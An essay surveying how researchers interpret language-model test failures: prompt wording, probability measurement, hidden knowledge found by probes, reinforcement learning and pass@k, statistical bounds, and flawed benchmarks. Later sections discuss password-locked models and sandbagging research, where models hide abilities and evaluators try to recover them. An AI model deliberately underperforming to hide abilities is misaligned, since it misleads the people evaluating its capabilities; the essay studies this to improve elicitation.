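Only the student who has no idea how to do half the questions clearly lacks some of the mathematics. To infer a missing ability from a failed prediction is to assume that every failure is like that student's. Nost expects people to fail through ignorance or tiredness, which is why a teacher can infer what a pupil understands from a score. He thinks language models constantly fail in the other three ways, and that they are always playing a character, whatever else they are doing.

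A single score of 50 percent is consistent with all of these students, but retaking the test would distinguish some of them. Over ten attempts, the ignorant student would fail the same questions every time. The random student would get almost every question right at least once, since the chance of failing a given question ten times in a row is about one in a thousand. The student who is sensitive to wording would keep failing the same questions until someone rephrased them.

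Nost used the example to criticise Gwern's proposed measure, the number of samples a reader must go through to find a good one. Gwern read 50 to 100 poems by the largest GPT-2 for each one he kept, but only about five by GPT-3. The measure shows a large improvement, but not why the rejected poems were bad. Nost's impression is that larger models make fewer mistakes, but that the reasons for the remaining mistakes are no easier to understand.

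### How many eyes does the sun have?

Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered simple factual questions well, such as who was president of the United States in 1955. It answered absurd questions just as readily, saying that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. A person would have objected to these questions, so one might conclude that GPT-3 couldn't tell sense from nonsense.

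*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports that Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that GPT-3 was trying to complete the text as the AI in the conversation would, not to be right. He added an introduction about a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then started objecting to nonsense. Asked how many bonks are in a quoit, it gave "yo" a probability of 36 percent and the start of an ordinary answer 17.5 percent.

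The post then tests a longer prompt with more examples, always taking the most probable answer. GPT-3 objected to 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it did not object to asked for the volume of a square, which people also ask seriously. GPT-3 had no way of answering five of the seven sensible questions it rejected, such as what Larry Page's Gmail password is.

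These totals make the prompt look somewhat better than it was. GPT-3 at first rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. The tester noticed that both examples beginning with "how" were nonsense and added two sensible ones. GPT-3 then answered the question, and the totals include this answer as a success. GPT-3 also rejected six of eight sensible questions that resembled the nonsense in the prompt, and the totals leave these out. One nonsense example was a question about where rocks learn to play the piano, and GPT-3 then rejected a question about where people learn to play it.

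The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was distinguishing ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He tested a similar prompt by a user of the forum LessWrong. He added "I don't know" as a third option, with three examples, because "yo be real" is also a natural reply to a question nobody could be expected to answer.

When Davis asked GPT-3 whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, it replied "yo be real". There are nine muses and eight planets, so the answer is no. GPT-3 replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to sort questions better than chance but not reliably, and cautioned that his sample was very small.

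A prompt that made GPT-3 object to everything would catch all 15 nonsense questions, so success on nonsense proves little unless GPT-3 still answers sensible questions under the same prompt. GPT-3 may have had a rough measure of how odd a question was, and the prompts may have changed how odd a question had to be before it objected. That would explain all these results. If so, Lacker's questions did not show whether GPT-3 could detect oddness. Davis's questions revealed a real weakness in telling unusual questions from meaningless ones, at least under prompts of this kind.

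### What sampling can prove

Wording can matter just as much when a task has a single right answer. In a comment on nost's draft, janus reports that GPT-3 correctly sorted a list of five whole numbers 28 percent of the time when the prompt described the task in plain English, and 50 percent of the time when the prompt gave ten solved examples. The success rate was 76 percent when the prompt looked like Python code with its documentation and contained no examples.

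The Python prompt gave GPT-3 no extra information about how to sort, so GPT-3 can't have scored low on the plain description because it lacked a method. Janus didn't know whether the weaker prompts led GPT-3 to use an inferior method or a corrupted version of the same one. Small differences in how reliably GPT-3 placed each number may also explain much of the gap in scores. If it placed each number independently, a score of 28 percent would mean it placed 78 percent of the numbers correctly, and a score of 76 percent would mean it placed 95 percent correctly.

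Sometimes a model doesn't attempt the task. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 translated French better when the prompt included more example translations. Nost points out that GPT-3 couldn't have learned French from 100 pairs of sentences, so the examples must have helped in some other way. When janus tried prompts without examples, GPT-3 often produced a blank line or more French. An average score doesn't show this, because a model that scores 0.6 out of 1 on half its translations and leaves the other half blank averages 0.3, the same as a model that translates everything badly. Janus's experiments suggested that GPT-3 translated about as well without examples when it attempted a translation.

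Elicitation is researchers' term for the effort to get a model to show an ability. In July 2020 Gwern reminded other users of GPT-3 that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". He wrote that when GPT-3 had failed him, he almost always eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

Repeated failures can still be good evidence that a model lacks an ability. If a model had the ability and any reasonable prompt would bring it out 30 percent of the time, ten such prompts would all fail only about 3 percent of the time. But this assumes that the prompts fail independently, and ten prompts by one person may share a flaw. Someone who only tried plain English descriptions of sorting would not discover how much better GPT-3 did with code.

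A correct answer can also mislead, because the model may have guessed or the prompt may have given away part of the answer. Nost adds that when people use their knowledge of language to improve a prompt, the result measures the human and the machine together. That matters less if one prompt works for every variation of a task, because the person can't have tailored it to each answer.

### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

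A researcher can test whether a model has learned English grammar by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The researcher can also quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. To answer, the model has to interpret the question, apply what it has learned to the quoted words and report the result. It can answer wrongly even if it would have continued the sentence correctly.

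In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting models with measuring their probabilities directly. They tested three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, deciding whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview, and preferring "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied". Measuring probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every comparison. The less a task or question resembled next-word prediction, the less closely the models' answers matched their own probabilities.

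Hu and Levy conclude that a model's poor answers to such questions can't show that it lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. They tested only three ways of asking, without examples in the prompt, so better prompts might have narrowed the gap. Linguists had been drawing large conclusions from similar questions. One group concluded from GPT-3's judgements of grammar that it critically lacked understanding of even common words.

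The linguist Roni Katzir argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence. A person who misreads a sentence may get it right with more time, but more time doesn't help a model, because its network and the text so far completely determine its probabilities. Hu and Levy reply that a model's probabilities for sentences can contain knowledge that its answers to questions don't show, and that examples or written reasoning can correct those answers. Katzir is right about a single prediction, but an ability concerns many possible texts, and a network that fails at a task after one text may succeed at the same task after another.

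Even a direct measurement can miss knowledge if it considers only the most probable token. OpenAI had suggested that small models would name George Washington as every president. Nost gave versions of GPT-2 a list of the presidents with their dates and checked how they ranked the possibilities for each new name. When a small model's top choice was wrong, the right name was often still among its ten most probable predictions.

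Such checks require access to a model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. OpenAI stopped offering arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

### Tests that are harder for small models

Infants of six to nine months can look towards a named object long before they can say its name. Psychologists use the term "task demands" for the challenges a test poses beyond the ability it is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether task demands affect weaker models more than stronger ones, as they affect younger children more than older ones.

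The researchers tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one question, a chair and a coat cost \$13 together, the chair costs \$10 more than the coat, and the task is to find the price of the coat. The right answer is \$1.50, but \$3 is tempting. In the more demanding version, the model had to write its answer, while in the less demanding one the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to \$1.50 and \$3. They also tested the models on number patterns, word prediction and grammar.

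For tasks with right and wrong answers, they measured the effect of the demands as a difference in log odds. If $a$ is a model's accuracy on the less demanding version and $b$ its accuracy on the more demanding one, then

$$\text{demand gap} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

A model that scores 70 percent on the less demanding version and 40 percent on the more demanding one has a gap of 1.25 in log-odds, while a model that scores 90 and 80 percent has a gap of 0.81.

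The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, except in the Pythia models, but the trend wasn't statistically significant for the questions with tempting answers. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, on number patterns and word prediction, and its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding versions. An ability that seems to appear only in large or fully trained models may therefore already exist in smaller or less trained models that fail because of the form of the test.

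But a less demanding test can also make a model look more able than it is. On the questions with tempting answers, small models gave the right answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but gave much more to answers that were neither. A model that rates \$1.50 as more likely than \$3, but some other answer as much more likely than both, hasn't worked out the price of the coat.

Task demands are less of a problem when we judge a base model by how well it predicts text. If it gives too little probability to what people wrote, it has failed at the task it was trained on, and there was no question for it to misunderstand.

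### Fair comparisons with people

Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers make allowances for people that they don't always make for models. In one study they discuss, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

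Researchers can disagree about which difficulties are extraneous. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the solver has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letters, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

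Millière and Rathkopf think the counting could explain the difference. They would call a difficulty extraneous if it is caused by parts of the system other than those that explain the system's successes. Without a criterion like this, anyone could excuse any failure by blaming an obstacle. In this case, one could give the model a tool that counts for it. If the model still couldn't solve the puzzles, counting could no longer excuse its failure.

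A model may also fail because it hasn't done enough calculation. Writing out intermediate steps can help, as the previous section described, but Millière and Rathkopf also describe a network that can repeat its internal calculation without writing anything. It had to fill a gap in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks, in which someone needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same parameters throughout, the network preferred "jars" after a few rounds of calculation and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

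One mechanism in a model can also interfere with another. The tiny clock-arithmetic network from the previous section had a general method, but its scores on new sums did not reflect this method until training removed the memorised answers that were interfering.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against denying that a model has an ability just because it uses a different method from people. A network with a general algorithm for addition can add, even if no human adds that way, whereas one that has memorised a huge table of sums can't. They think human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that an ability doesn't have to be humanlike to count. This is their reply to the objection that human thought must be the standard because it is the only undisputed example of thinking that uses language, and because models learn from human text. They think the most direct way to find out whether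 an extraneous factor caused a failure is to look inside the network.

### Answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that models have stored but don't express. They count a model as knowing a fact to the extent that it scores right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of one right answer $a$ and one plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$. If $S$ is some way of scoring answers, then

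$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs in } \Omega}.$$

The score can come from outside or inside the network. Outside scores use only the probabilities that a model gives to tokens, such as its probability of writing an answer or of answering "True" when asked whether that answer is correct. The inside score comes from a probe that the researchers trained to recognise right answers from the network's internal activity. They kept the test facts out of the probe's training data. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if the inside score ranks answers better than any outside score.

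One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The researchers compared each of two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Its judgement of whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

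Gekhman and colleagues tested versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to judge which were correct. On average, the probe's score was 40 percent higher than the best outside score (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 14 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma.

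For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2 percent when the researchers counted only cases where the model had given no correct answer in any wording and had assigned the reference answer a probability below 1 percent. An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples may still be possible, since one with a probability of 0.3 percent would be missing about one time in 20.

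This also limited how much the researchers could improve the models' accuracy. Choosing the most probable token at each step gave the right answer 21.2 percent of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7 percent. When the researchers added the right answer wherever it was missing from the samples, the probe chose correctly 32 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't measure what the models could do unaided.

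### Does information inside a network count as an ability?

An X-ray contains information about whether a patient has a tumour, and a classifier trained on labelled X-rays may be able to extract it, but the X-ray itself cannot diagnose cancer. Likewise, a probe that succeeds on a network's activity shows that the information is there, but not that the network can use it. Millière and Rathkopf caution that researchers can sometimes decode a feature that plays no significant part in what a network does.

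A probe can even succeed by exploiting quirks of the test. He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Earlier work had found that such classifiers can do surprisingly well on random data, so they also tested each probe on random numbers in place of the network's activity. They then multiplied the original score by $2(1-r)$, where $r$ is the score on random numbers. A score of 90 percent falls to 72 if the probe gets 60 percent on random numbers, but stays the same if it gets 50.

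With this correction, the probes averaged 97 percent on questions of sentence structure, but the models averaged only 56.1 percent when the researchers asked them which sentence was better. He and colleagues treat the probe's score as a measure of the models' true competence. That seems too strong, because the probe is a classifier trained separately on labelled examples.

The same study offers better evidence that the information is useful to the models. Post-training improved the models' answers about grammar but didn't significantly change what the probes could detect. So, at least for grammar, it seems to have taught the models to use or report information they already had. It improved their answers about what words mean much less.

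The factual questions are stronger evidence of stored knowledge than the grammar test. A classifier might work out whether a sentence is grammatical from the sentence itself, without much help from the network, but the question about the Volvo B58 doesn't contain its answer. The probe hadn't been trained on the test facts either, so the information that separated right answers from wrong ones must largely have come from the network. The models could also use some of this knowledge, since they judged answers better than they produced them.

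Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. Many people can pick out a composer's name from a list but couldn't have written it down. If "can answer the question" means writing the answer without help, a model that never does so in 1,000 attempts lacks the ability. The combined system has the ability if someone is allowed to suggest answers and a probe to choose among them. Intervening in a network is one way to test whether it uses the information a probe finds. For example, the skill vector that Karvonen added to his chess model changed how well it played.

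Hidden knowledge also challenges the premise that training would have made a model use an ability wherever it helped. A network that has stored the name of a bus's maker could lower its loss by giving that name more probability where it comes next in a text. Gekhman and colleagues found cases where models did not do this when answering questions. But their models had all gone through post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how well the base models used the same facts.

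### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason. A model writes many solutions to problems in mathematics or programming, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This can greatly improve the model's scores, but researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or only makes the model better at using those it already had.

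*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with enough attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

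For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent. After training, it solves the first in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the second.

| | Average success with 1 attempt | Average success with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 96% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better in ordinary use, but the model can no longer find a solution that it used to find with enough attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in one training run, where success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while success within 256 attempts fell. On one mathematics competition, they found that a base model could solve almost every problem that its trained version could. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although they checked this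 on only two problems.

### When enough attempts become guessing

A success among many attempts may be luck. Answers in the American competition that Yue and colleagues used, the AIME, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that chose one at random would be right once in a thousand attempts, but its chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts is

$$1-(0.999)^{1024} \approx 0.64.$$

A program that guessed numbers at random, with many attempts at each problem, would appear to solve 64 percent of the problems without doing any mathematics. A language model can score higher by guessing only plausible numbers. With unlimited attempts, even a program that chose tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof.

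Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rare successes. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems that the base model had solved, all with success rates below 5 percent. They also found one for five of six problems from the competition, after leaving out an ambiguous case. They saw similar results in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. So guessing doesn't explain most of the rare successes they examined, although the number of competition problems is small.

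A correct solution found once in 1,000 attempts is also of little use unless someone can recognise it. Reinforcement learning does add capabilities under the first section's stricter definition, which requires reliable success, but in these experiments it mostly didn't if one success in many attempts is enough. The dispute is about more than definitions, because researchers can also ask whether training ever produces solutions that the base model wouldn't find in any realistic number of attempts.

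Yue and colleagues found little sign of this, but they tested particular open models and training methods, and left open whether much more training could change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims instead that reinforcement learning with a curriculum (a planned order of training problems, often from easier to harder) can take reasoning beyond the base model.

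Simple arithmetic suggests why the order of training could matter. Suppose a problem has four steps and a model gets each one right 5 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so eight attempts would almost never include a success to reward. But if the model first practises each step separately, eight attempts at a step will include a success about a third of the time. Once it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it will solve the whole problem in 66 percent of attempts. One could call that a new ability or four old ones made reliable, but the base model would almost certainly have failed all of 1,000 attempts at the whole problem.

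The answers that never appeared in Gekhman and colleagues' samples suggest that repeated sampling doesn't find everything a base model has stored. Repeated sampling also doesn't set an upper bound on what the network could learn. Yue and colleagues also examined a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. The trained model solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they compared, although the two networks had the same size and design.

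## Testing whether a failure marks a limit

A network that fails may succeed after further training, as the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did. Anyone who calls a failure a limit therefore has to say which changes wouldn't help the model, and then try them.

Successes are easier to interpret. If a model sorts a list correctly, and neither luck nor the prompt supplied the answer, then it can sort such a list under those conditions. That is a lower bound on its ability. An upper bound also covers conditions that nobody may have tried. Let $C$ be the range of conditions in question, such as every prompt of up to a page with no tools and no further training, and let $p(c)$ be the model's success rate under condition $c$. Then

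$$\text{lower bound: } p(c) \ge \ell \text{ for some } c \in C, \qquad \text{upper bound: } p(c) \le u \text{ for every } c \in C.$$

Testing a model under one condition can prove that it has at least a certain level of ability, or disprove a claim that its ability stops below that level. Such a test can prove that the model can do no better only if no other condition is more favourable.

The range of prompts also needs a limit, because some prompts supply the capability being tested. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) count a model as having a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. By this standard, a reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but can't contain a French–English dictionary. They acknowledge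 that this makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt might exist but be hard to find.

### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose a model fails every one of $n$ independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

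The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. After 300 failures the limit is 1 percent.

The formula applies only to independent attempts. If a researcher gives a model each of 30 problems ten times, and the model either always solves a given problem or never does, the researcher has 30 independent results, not 300. The limit for new problems of the same kind is then about 10 percent.

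The limit also applies only to the prompt and settings of those attempts, as *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) makes unusually explicit. It tested two models with one prompt each, at each model's lowest inference-time setting, and notes that its results put no bound on the effect of another prompt or a larger reasoning budget.

Trying more prompts gives only limited evidence that a failure marks a limit. If 20 prompts chosen at random from the reasonable ones all fail, then with 95 percent confidence at most 14 percent of reasonable prompts work. But people who want a model to succeed keep looking until they find a prompt that works, and if 14 percent do, there are plenty to find.

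One success among many failures doesn't prove much about reliability either. With one success in 100 attempts, the 95 percent lower confidence limit on the success rate is only 0.05 percent.

### How much one failure should count

Able models fail too. Suppose a model with some ability fails a certain test 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the wording often throws it off, while a model without the ability fails 95 percent of the time and otherwise guesses right. By Bayes' rule, a failure changes the odds like this:

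$$\frac{P(\text{unable}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{able}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{unable})}{P(\text{able})}\times\frac{0.95}{0.60}.$$

One failure therefore multiplies the odds of inability by about 1.6. Someone who was 50 percent sure that the model lacks the ability should now be 61 percent sure, and someone who was 20 percent sure should now be 28 percent sure. But a success multiplies the odds of ability by 0.40/0.05, or 8, so it takes five independent failures to outweigh one success.

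How strongly a failure suggests that a model lacks an ability depends mostly on how often models with that ability fail. If they failed only 5 percent of the time, as a good pupil might on an easy question, one failure would multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by 19.

Ten independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks the ability by about 99, but ten failures under similar prompts raise them far less. Suppose that half of all prompt styles confuse the able model, so that it fails 95 percent of the time with them, just like the unable one, and 25 percent of the time with the rest. Its average failure rate is still 60 percent.

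| Failures in a row | Odds of inability multiply by, if all prompts share one style | Odds of inability multiply by, if each prompt has a new random style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 99 |

The multiplier never goes above 2 with a single prompt style, however many times the model fails, because an able model would fail with half of all styles anyway. A tester with an hour should use it to try different kinds of prompt.

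### Food at the end of the maze

Training the model on the task, as nost recommends, avoids some of this uncertainty. Nost calls such a test "ecological" because it gives the system a direct signal about what the tester wants, as the food in the maze does for the mouse. For a language model, the signal can be further training on solved examples (fine-tuning), or a reward if the model is part of a program that learns to play a text game. A prompt only describes the task, and the model may misinterpret the description.

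Misreading the prompt also distorts comparisons between models. If a larger model scores higher than a smaller one under the same prompt, it may be better at the task or better at inferring which task the prompt's writer intended. Nost thinks people usually attribute the whole improvement to ability at the task.

His main example compares GPT-3 with BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 on standard language tasks by putting solved examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On most tasks, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large did after fine-tuning. Nost concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than these results showed, or making the network 500 times larger had added hardly any intelligence. He compared the published scores to the IQ score of a superintelligent alien who took the test while drunk and distracted.

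BERT-Large usually had more examples to learn from, though nost says the difference was often small. He first wrote that nobody knew which explanation was right. Four months later he corrected this, because a method called P-tuning had already made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on these tasks. He knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3. The comparison shows that prompted scores can't serve as an upper bound on a model's abilities, though it doesn't settle how capable GPT-3 was.

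Researchers might test Dumbledore's return this way by training GPT-3 further on stories that each end with a list of the characters still alive, then giving it new stories with unfamiliar names. If its lists were correct after a few dozen examples, GPT-3 could already keep track of who had died but had not used that ability when it wrote its film summary. If they were correct only after a million examples, the training might have taught it to keep track.

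### Revealing an ability or teaching it

The amount of information in the examples is one clue. As Nost pointed out about French, 100 pairs of sentences can't contain a language. The same reasoning applies to multiple-choice tests. With four options, 300 correct answers carry at most 600 bits, about as much as a computer uses to store 75 typed characters. The questions also contain some facts, but if a model's scores in law and medicine rise sharply after 300 questions, it must have known most of the law and medicine beforehand.

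Another clue is how much of the network has to change. According to nost, a purist would freeze all the model's internal numbers and train only a small component attached to its output, since fine-tuning might create an ability that wasn't there. He doubts this matters much, because researchers had obtained the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, constants that the network adds at each stage of its calculation. He describes this as turning up or down the patterns that a network can already recognise. That is plausible, but a small change might still teach the model something new, especially with many examples.

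Transfer to new cases is probably the most convincing sign that a model already had an ability. If training on geometry problems also improves the model's algebra, those problems can't have supplied the algebra. As a control, researchers could give the same problems to a network that has never learned anything related and see whether it improves as fast.

None of these clues is decisive for an ordinary model, because nobody knows beforehand what it can do. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by building models with a hidden ability they already knew about. These "password-locked" models performed well at a task if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability came back. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining bugs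 and answering multiple-choice questions.

On the tasks that required long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because each answer contains so little information. Training on one type of problem usually restored performance on the others too, although this varied by subject on the multiple-choice test. In experiments limited to very small networks and an artificial task, training also restored an ability that models had learned to hide from the start of their training, though it took two to four times as many examples.

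These results support nost's confidence in fine-tuning. Failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations is better evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure under a prompt. But the method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Locked models trained on a mediocre model's answers did better than that model but didn't reach their own hidden level, however many answers were used.

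Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this matters for real evaluations. Anthropic tested its Claude 3 model for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier version was worse at the tasks being demonstrated, the test may have underestimated Claude 3's abilities. The same problem would affect any model more capable than the people or programs that write its demonstrations.

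Rewarding correct answers, without demonstrations, often recovered the ability too, but the result depended on how good the model's initial attempts were. In mathematics, the locked models imitated a model so weak that they seldom produced a correct solution to reward, and training recovered less of the ability. A failure to improve under reward is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing, unless the model had a reasonable chance of producing a correct answer.

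A planted ability may also be easier to find than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues had specially trained the hidden abilities, which probably made them easier to bring out. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that models which underperform for other reasons could be harder to test than password-locked ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly argues that if almost any method recovers a planted ability, success is little evidence that a method is good. It also notes the opposite danger, that the planting might destroy the ability and leave researchers with nothing to recover.

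### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Even a failure that occurs every time needs interpreting, because a test that measures an ability in people may measure something else in a model. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake.

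Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of ways in which people interpret a concept, including the correct one. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions that only the correct interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_h$ answers perfectly, so a person who passes it must understand the concept. A model might pass with an interpretation outside $\mathcal{F}_h$, then fail questions that any person who had passed would find easy. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a "potemkin", after the fake villages in the Potemkin legend.

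"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model still failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example, and just as often when asked to edit one. It also misclassified roughly 28 percent of examples, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained how an ABAB rhyme works, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

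The researchers also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2 percent. Unlike the person with the 5-8-5 haiku, a model that contradicts itself doesn't have one consistent wrong idea.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat these failures as a lack of understanding, which goes further than their evidence supports. Finding a rhyme takes more than knowing what a rhyme scheme is, and a model may fail for any of the reasons in the previous section. They also give examples of errors that people who can define these concepts wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often such people fail the same tasks, so we can't tell how much of the 40 percent is peculiar to models.

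The framework still affects how we should interpret failures, though the paper doesn't dwell on this. When a person fails an easy question, we infer that they would also fail harder questions on the subject. That inference depends on the same human pattern. If a model can define a rhyme scheme but fail to use it, it may also fail at something easy and succeed at something hard.

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, found another difference of this sort. They had people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the same tasks in two ways, by writing an answer and by choosing among several. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the models wrote better answers than people did but was worse at choosing. Both models did so on seven of them. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a document every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly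 wrong. People's accuracy stayed high in both cases.

People who can write a good summary can nearly always recognise one, so a person who failed the multiple-choice version would probably write badly too. GPT-4's result of 19 percent, however, would have been a poor guide to its writing. Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite for factual questions, where models judged answers better than they produced them. Neither kind of test can replace the other, and a failure is mainly evidence that the model lacks the version of the ability that the researchers tested.

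### Equal instructions

In the study of nested clauses, the models appeared to have a limit because people had received more instruction. The limit disappeared when Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples too. The fairest way to compare people and models is to give both the same instructions, examples and feedback, or to test both with and without them.

Testing a person and a model under the same conditions doesn't always make the comparison fair. A person playing a game remembers the plan behind their last move, but a model has access to its earlier plan only if the surrounding software keeps a record and passes it back. A model with a programming tool also has an advantage over a person with neither a computer nor paper.

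A comparison with people also needs to define human performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a general intelligence test from the organisation ARC Prize, made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent, on a scale that also takes account of how many moves a player needs. By that estimate, a model that scored 50 percent would slightly beat the average tester while still falling far short of what people can do.

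### When the answer key is wrong

Even an able model couldn't reasonably find the answers to some questions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its change to the code passes automatic tests that it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

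The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems. In 35.5 percent of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution and would have rejected many correct ones. In one example, the problem was to fix a program that ignored certain information about data types. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

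Sixty-four failures on such a problem are little more evidence of inability than one, because they all have the same cause. An able model would fail as often as an unable one, so by Bayes' rule each failure would leave the odds of inability unchanged.

OpenAI audited the problems that o3 solved least often and found 59.4 percent of them flawed. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of all 500. If a model couldn't legitimately solve any of them, its highest possible score would be about 84 percent. The best published score had stalled at 80.9 percent, so the stall may have been largely due to flaws in the test.

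Flaws in a test can also raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it relied on its memory of the software's release notes for a setting that the problem didn't mention. The solution still counted under the test's rules.

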